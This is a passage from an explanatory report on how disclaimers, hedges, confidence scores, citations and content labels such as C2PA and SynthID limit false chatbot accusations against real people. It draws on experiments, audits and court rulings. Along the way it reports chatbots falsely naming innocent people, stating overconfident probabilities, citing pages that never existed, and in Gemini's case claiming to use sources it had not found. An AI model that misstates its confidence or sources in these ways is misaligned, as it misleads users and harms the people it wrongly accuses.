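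Before each release, companies could test whether the new version repeats false claims that people have already complained about. They would keep every confirmed complaint and write perhaps 50 different questions for each that might bring the false claim back. With 1,000 complaints, that is 50,000 questions, a small number compared with the tests that a major model already goes through. They could then publish how many of the claims returned. Access to the list would have to be tightly restricted, since it would contain a thousand false accusations attached to real names.

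## Warnings and confidence signals

A company can have its chatbot answer a question with a signal of doubt instead of declining it. A standing disclaimer is a fixed notice near the chat, such as "AI can make mistakes." A hedge is a word inside the answer, such as "possibly." A numerical confidence is a probability the model outputs for its own answer. A similarity score is the number face search software gives each candidate.

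A warning or confidence signal can protect a wrongly named person only if it differs between right and wrong answers, readers notice it and act differently because of it, and it stays with the name when someone reposts the answer. The table compares the signals on the first and last of these conditions.

| Signal | Does it vary with accuracy? | What a screenshot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | No, every answer carries the same one | Nothing, if the picture shows only the answer |
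| Hedge | Only if the model hedges its weak answers more | The word, until somebody retells the claim without it |
| Numerical confidence | Only if the model is well calibrated | The number, with the same risk |
| Similarity score | It measures resemblance, which a lookalike also has | Often nothing, since people share the face and the name |

### Standing disclaimers

The evidence that standing disclaimers work is weak. In the randomized trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that the standard notice did not significantly change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

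Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found some benefit from reminding people to verify AI advice. They gave 400 people logic questions from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about as often as it was right, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with the reminder. On the logic questions, this group rejected wrong advice 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent without the reminder, and accepted good advice slightly more often. The reminder did not clearly help with the jars.

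The experiment probably overstates how well disclaimers work in practice. Participants had already thought about each question, and the reminder was part of the advice, whereas most chatbot disclaimers appear at the bottom of the screen. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

More detailed warnings do lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed most of their 500 participants cards with examples of the risks of using chatbots for health questions. The others saw only the usual notice. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.73 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among the rest. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and trust fell most among those who knew least about AI. The study did not test whether the cards helped people spot false answers.

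Lower trust in a chatbot also may not reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Flattery is harder to discount than a false fact, so the result may not carry over to false claims, but Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that hallucination warnings, too, lower trust without reducing influence.

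People's memories are an unreliable guide to whether they noticed a warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which 79 percent of those who saw a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them remembered it afterward. But 29.5 percent of those who saw no label said they remembered one identifying the chatbot as AI. The notice about persuasion reduced persuasion, perhaps because it described what the chatbot was doing in that conversation.

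Other research also suggests that specific warnings work better than general ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people catch AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. In one study, by Spearing and colleagues, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. In another, by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three different kinds of task. For questions about people, the equivalent would be a notice beside the answer that the software often confuses people with similar names, which none of these experiments tested.

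### Hedges and highlighted doubts

A hedge can vary from one answer to the next, so it could in principle show readers which answers to doubt, but its wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

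Hedging can also make people reject correct answers. Bo and colleagues gave another group advice with the uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. On the logic questions, this group rejected 62 percent of the wrong advice, against 44 percent without highlighting. It also accepted less of the good advice, 52 percent against 66, though that difference could have been chance. On the jars, 30 percent of people adopted good advice almost in full, against 47 percent without highlighting, a statistically significant difference. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

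Villavicencio and colleagues tested different ways of showing an AI model's uncertainty to 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions and could see an AI answer to each one. Half of the AI answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer.

| | No signal | Uncertainty bar |
|---|---|---|
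| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.0% | 76.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Final answers that were correct | 65.7% | 61.7% |

All three differences are in the wrong direction, but none is large enough to rule out chance in groups of 48 people. One likely cause is that the model rated its own confidence, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. In a second group, highlighting uncertain words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent, perhaps because the unmarked words looked as if someone had checked them. A third group saw a separate score for each step of the reasoning, and followed fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no signal. That is the worst result for a person the answer accuses, because a search might clear them.

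Visible contradictions seem to warn readers better than general expressions of doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contradicted themselves. A chatbot could use this by running a question several times and showing the reader any conflicting answers. But if the question is who committed a crime, the chatbot would then name several people instead of one.

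### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A stated confidence is calibrated if the answers a model gives at 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They graded the results with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90 percent and is wrong scores 0.81 on that question, and if it is right it scores 0.01, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25 percent every time will average 0.1875.

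Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. Newer models are now in use, but the results show that a buyer can't infer good calibration from a recent release date.

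Some of the questions asked for things no model could be expected to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Most models recognized that they were guessing and gave a probability of about 25 percent. That is encouraging, because a model also can't know the name of a driver whose face is too blurred to make out. But the researchers had asked for a probability, and there were no posts suggesting an answer. A user on X normally asks only for the name, and the retrieved posts may all give the same one.

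Without such a request, models tend to sound confident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier research, including a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favor decisive answers and seldom hedge. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe. If that holds for accusations, models would indicate the least doubt when making the most serious ones.

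A model's stated confidence can still help rank its answers when the probabilities are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Between a problem it solved and one it failed, it had given the solved one the higher probability about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

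Confidence scores that rank claims correctly would help someone decide which problems to try first, but a rule against accusing anyone at less than 99 percent confidence works only if the scores are accurate. A model that assigns 99 percent confidence to claims that are true 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent to claims that are true half the time, ranks them correctly but would still make many false accusations under that rule.

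*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the internal activity of the models tested, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it considerably more accurate. A company that runs its own model could make the same adjustment, but a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets only the stated confidence.

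### How labels sway people who compare faces

In a face search, a person usually makes the final comparison after seeing what the software found. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labeled "same person" or "different people," with most of the labels correct. In all three experiments, people did worse on the pairs with wrong labels. Participants were told to disregard the labels, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*.

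The source of the earlier decision does not seem to matter. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked. Labels shifted the ratings by a similar amount whether the researchers credited them to a computer or to another person. Telling a detective that a match came from software is therefore unlikely to weaken its influence.

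In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, the software's decisions swayed reviewers more when masks hid part of the face. Blurred security video may well have the same effect.

A similarity score is somewhat better than a bare verdict. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the real output of a highly accurate system. People were equally accurate whether they saw its score or only its decision, but those who saw only the decision leaned toward "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant did as well as the system, which made no errors on these faces, so the experiment can't show whether a score would help a reviewer catch a wrong match like the one in Robert Williams's case in Detroit.

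A second examiner who compares the faces without knowing which one the software ranked first would not be influenced by the label, but would still be influenced by the resemblance that put the face on the list. The score also tends to get lost as the match is passed on. A witness who picks someone from a photo lineup doesn't see it, just as people who read a screenshot of a chatbot's answer don't see the disclaimer.

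### Why "possibly" protects the reader more than the accused

Almost all of these experiments measured how a signal affects the person using the software, not the accused person, who is not in the conversation. If the chatbot in the hit-and-run example had written that the driver was "possibly" the baker, the man who asked could have checked the name or dropped it. But the reply would still have publicly linked the baker to the crash, and strangers would have known whom to look up.

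Suppose 10,000 people read the hedged answer and 1 percent act on it by calling or messaging her or canceling an order. Suppose also that 3 percent would have acted on a flat statement, and that some people repost the claim without the hedge.

| What people read | Who acts | People acting |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is the baker | 3% of 10,000 | 300 |
| The driver is possibly the baker | 1% of 10,000 | 100 |
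| The same, but a quarter of them see a repost without "possibly" | 1% of 7,500 and 3% of 2,500 | 150 |
| No name | Nobody | 0 |

In this example, the hedge reduces the harm by two thirds, a much larger effect than most of the experiments found, but a hundred people still contact the baker.

Even a well-calibrated chatbot can direct harassment at innocent people. Suppose it says "possibly" when it is 30 percent sure, and is right 30 percent of the time. Ten such answers about ten different crimes would name three culprits and seven innocent people. If 10,000 people read each answer and 1 percent of them act on it, 700 of the 1,000 who act will target someone innocent. A chatbot should therefore leave the name out when its confidence is below the threshold for accusing a private person, even if its hedge would be accurate.

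### What courts make of a warning

The rulings so far differ on how much a warning protects an AI company. Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck* left the question of Google's disclaimers for later, and the Munich judges held Google liable for AI Overviews that displayed no warning.

The Georgia court assumed that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings would verify the answer, but many people in these experiments saw a warning and followed wrong advice anyway. A court can hold a reasonable reader to a higher standard than people usually meet, and the journalist in *Walters* had much more reason to doubt the answer than an on-screen notice. But where the only warning was the ordinary footer, a plaintiff could reasonably call an expert to testify about the trial with medical students.

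A disclaimer that software makes mistakes also does little to answer Starbuck's allegation of deliberate bias. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

Air Canada also lost the argument that a customer could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information. The case concerned a customer, not someone the chatbot had accused.

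Someone who is accused in public has a stronger reply to a company that points to its disclaimer, because many of the people who read the accusation never used the chatbot. The hotel manager who canceled the baker's order after seeing a screenshot had no disclaimer in front of her, so a company would struggle to argue that she ignored one.

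## Source links and content labels

Provenance, meaning information about where something came from, can give readers a way to check an answer they doubt. For a claim, it is usually a link to a supporting page. For a picture, it is a record or mark showing which camera or software produced the file. Good provenance for a picture does not guarantee that the name beside it is right; the photograph that strangers used to accuse Christi Hill was genuine.

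### How links get into an answer

As Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Google presents the links in an AI Overview as evidence for its text. To check a claim, the reader has to open the page, find the passage and make sure it is about the same person.

A working link proves only that the page exists. The model may have written the sentence from its training data and linked to a page on the same subject. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical overviews, found that overviews without links scored about as well on physicians' criteria as those with links. One explanation it offers is that the links may not reflect what the model used.

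The linked page may itself be AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detection tool, which classified about 16 percent as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, but if even half of those pages were AI-written, an AI search engine could easily cite a page that repeats a chatbot's false claim about a person as confirmation of that claim, much as Grok can rely on posts that quote Grok.

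### Audits of citations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes one of the largest tests. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
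|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Some answers linked to pages that did not contain the claim, and others had no links at all. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it credited a broadcaster or other source wrongly or in a way that nobody could verify. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also linked to pages that had never existed. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that only look like research "ceremonial citations."

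The test may have made Gemini look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to do so without finding the pages. The raters were also judging how assistants treated journalism from the raters' own employers. The assistants have also changed since the test. Between two rounds of the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent.

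Xu and colleagues tested AI Overviews in March and April 2026. They ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 overviews, and split the overviews into about 98,000 claims. They then used software to compare each claim with the cited pages. The software found no support for 11 percent of the claims. The cited pages did not mention most of these claims, but they contradicted 2.7 percent of all claims. About 58 percent of the overviews the researchers could check contained at least one unsupported claim.

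The software could not read social media posts, which some overviews cited. If every doubtful claim in those overviews were supported, the rate would fall to about 5 percent. Weather forecasts and other pages that change hourly also inflated the count.

In another respect, the test was too lenient for people with common names. In Ashley MacIsaac's case, the articles about the other man may well have been accurate. A program that checks only whether the page mentions a conviction, and not whose it is, would mark the false claim about MacIsaac as supported. None of these audits measured how often a cited page was about someone else.

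Counting links doesn't help readers judge an answer's accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions and found no significant relation between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave links in 98 percent of its answers and was right 85 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 85 percent and was right 94 percent of the time. Research reviewed in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that people still rate an answer with more citations as more credible, whether or not the citations support it.

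A chatbot may also give a wrong answer even when a good source is available. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published its corrections.

### How often readers open the links

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The share of answers that users check is presumably lower, because those who click won't do so every time.

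Google's overviews seem to discourage checking. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by a third. The experiment did not measure whether people opened the links inside the overviews, but its results fit the Munich judges' view that few users would look further after reading an answer that makes sense on its own. A hotel manager who reads that a baker fled a crash probably wouldn't check either.

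### How a file carries its origin

The main standard for signed records of how a picture was made or edited comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls these records Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits the picture notes its name and what it did. It adds a digest, a long number that changes if the file changes, and signs the record with a secret key. A checking program confirms the signature with the signer's public certificate and computes the digest again. If the two digests differ, the file has changed since it was signed.

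The C2PA standard lets the signer leave some parts of the file out of the digest, so changes to those parts go unnoticed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes this and notes that C2PA was never designed to determine whether a picture is authentic, although some of its promoters have suggested otherwise.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on data attached to the file, but it carries much less information than a signed record. In Google's SynthID, one neural network makes changes to the image that are too small for people to see, and a detector looks for the pattern.

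The person posting can add a label visible to the public, or the platform's software can read a record or watermark and display a label such as "Made with AI."

According to OpenAI, its marks show that one of its tools probably processed a file. They do not show who made the file, how much the tool changed, or whether the context is right. A genuine photograph of a crime could therefore look fake to a checker if someone had used ChatGPT to brighten it. A missing mark does not show whether a picture is genuine either, since most pictures never had one. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 sampled images.

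OpenAI now also watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU, by steering the model's choices among likely words to form a pattern that a detector can recognize. The EU's code of practice does not require this for passages under about 150 words, and most accusations are shorter than that.

### Which marks survive on social media

Screenshots and many uploads remove signed records. Watermarks hold up better, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists SynthID's robustness to common image edits as over 99 percent. Heavy cropping or compression can still destroy a watermark. Someone can also forge a watermark to make a genuine picture appear AI-made, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

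Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on September 21, 2026, in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them from a new account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The table shows what the tools embedded and what X did with their files.

| Tool | Signed C2PA record | SynthID watermark | Labeled on X |
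|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adobe | Yes | No | No |
| CapCut | Yes | No | No |
| Meta AI, Kling AI, HappyHorse | No, only unsigned metadata | No | No |
| Luma | No | No | No |

X labeled files from its own company's chatbot and from the three tools that use both methods. It does not disclose how it detects AI content. The four platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

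Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the files again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. Grok's pictures have no SynthID watermark, so a file that someone saves from X and posts on Facebook will probably have no detectable mark.

The test was small, and results change quickly. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on a similar test in March 2026, in which Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 AI files and the best platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labeled 67 percent. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) traced many of the failures to platforms that read one kind of metadata but not another. Instagram appeared to ignore C2PA records at the time, but it seems to have fixed this, since by September it labeled the files from Gemini,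 OpenAI and Grok.

Platforms label ordinary posts less often than test files, because people often strip the marks or use tools that add none. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 500 posts by hand and found 43 deepfakes in searches on subjects such as war and elections. Only 14 of these had a platform label.

### Whether a label would have stopped the "Steve Grove" rumor

X now labels Grok's pictures, but it did not do so reliably when users "unmasked" the immigration officer in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reported that X began showing "Manipulated media" warnings three weeks later. X's first rule requiring anyone to disclose AI content, introduced in March, covered only paid creators who post videos of armed conflict, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*.

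AFP found that the head of an anti-Trump political action committee had posted the pictures with the words "We need his name," and that the post had more than 1.3 million views. He later said he had deleted it after he "learned it was AI," though AFP could still see it. If that was his reason, a label on the pictures might have stopped him from posting them.

Other people, like the poster Duke quoted, knew that Grok had made the picture and shared it anyway. Someone who believes that AI can see under a mask would read "Made with Grok" only as confirmation that the tool had worked. A useful label would have to explain that the lower half of the face is invented and resembles nobody in particular.

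The name also spread without the picture, so a label could have done little for the newspaper publisher. Fact-checkers identified the picture's origin on January 8, after the name had circulated overnight. A label posted with the picture could have shown its origin some hours earlier. It would probably have reduced but not prevented the harassment of the gun shop owner, who resembled the picture.

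Research gives no reason to expect much more from labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite some studies in which labels informed viewers and helped against misinformation, and others in which labels did not undo a deepfake's effect and made unlabeled fakes more believable.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. The European Commission's guidelines define deepfakes to include pictures of people who could plausibly exist, so an invented face under a real officer's cap would probably qualify. But the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which would cover most of the people who asked Grok to remove the mask.

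### A source check for claims about people

Neither a link nor a label shows whether the evidence is about the person named, which is what matters to someone named wrongly. The stricter check proposed for chatbots with retrieval already requires a reliable source that makes the accusation and details that rule out namesakes. It should also require the original report or record, not a summary, and a date that fits the event.

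The Minneapolis case allows a comparison, because the *Star Tribune* identified the real officer the day after the shooting.

| Requirement | The name "Steve Grove" | The newspaper's identification |
|---|---|---|
| A source that names the person | None, only posts | Court documents |
| Details that rule out namesakes | Neither man worked for ICE, and one lived in Missouri | A car had dragged the officer in Bloomington, Minnesota, as officials had described |
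| An original report | Nobody could find one, and Brumfiel called the origin unclear | The court documents themselves |
| A date that fits | Yes, the posts appeared that night | Yes, the dragging happened in June 2025 |

The first requirement would have caught the error. No official, court record or news report named a Steve Grove on the night of the shooting, so the check would have ended before anyone looked for a man to fit the name. Details about namesakes would have cleared the two men only after people had found them, and people could still have looked for a third. The date would not have helped here, but it matters more in cases like the Texas flood accusation, where the video was years older than the flood.

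In the first hours, a chatbot that applied the check could have told users only that no reliable source had named anyone. Developers need to be careful with that answer, because finding no source for an accusation is a reason not to repeat it but doesn't by itself prove that the person is innocent. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity about a gesture by Elon Musk, for example, the assistant found nothing on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made it.
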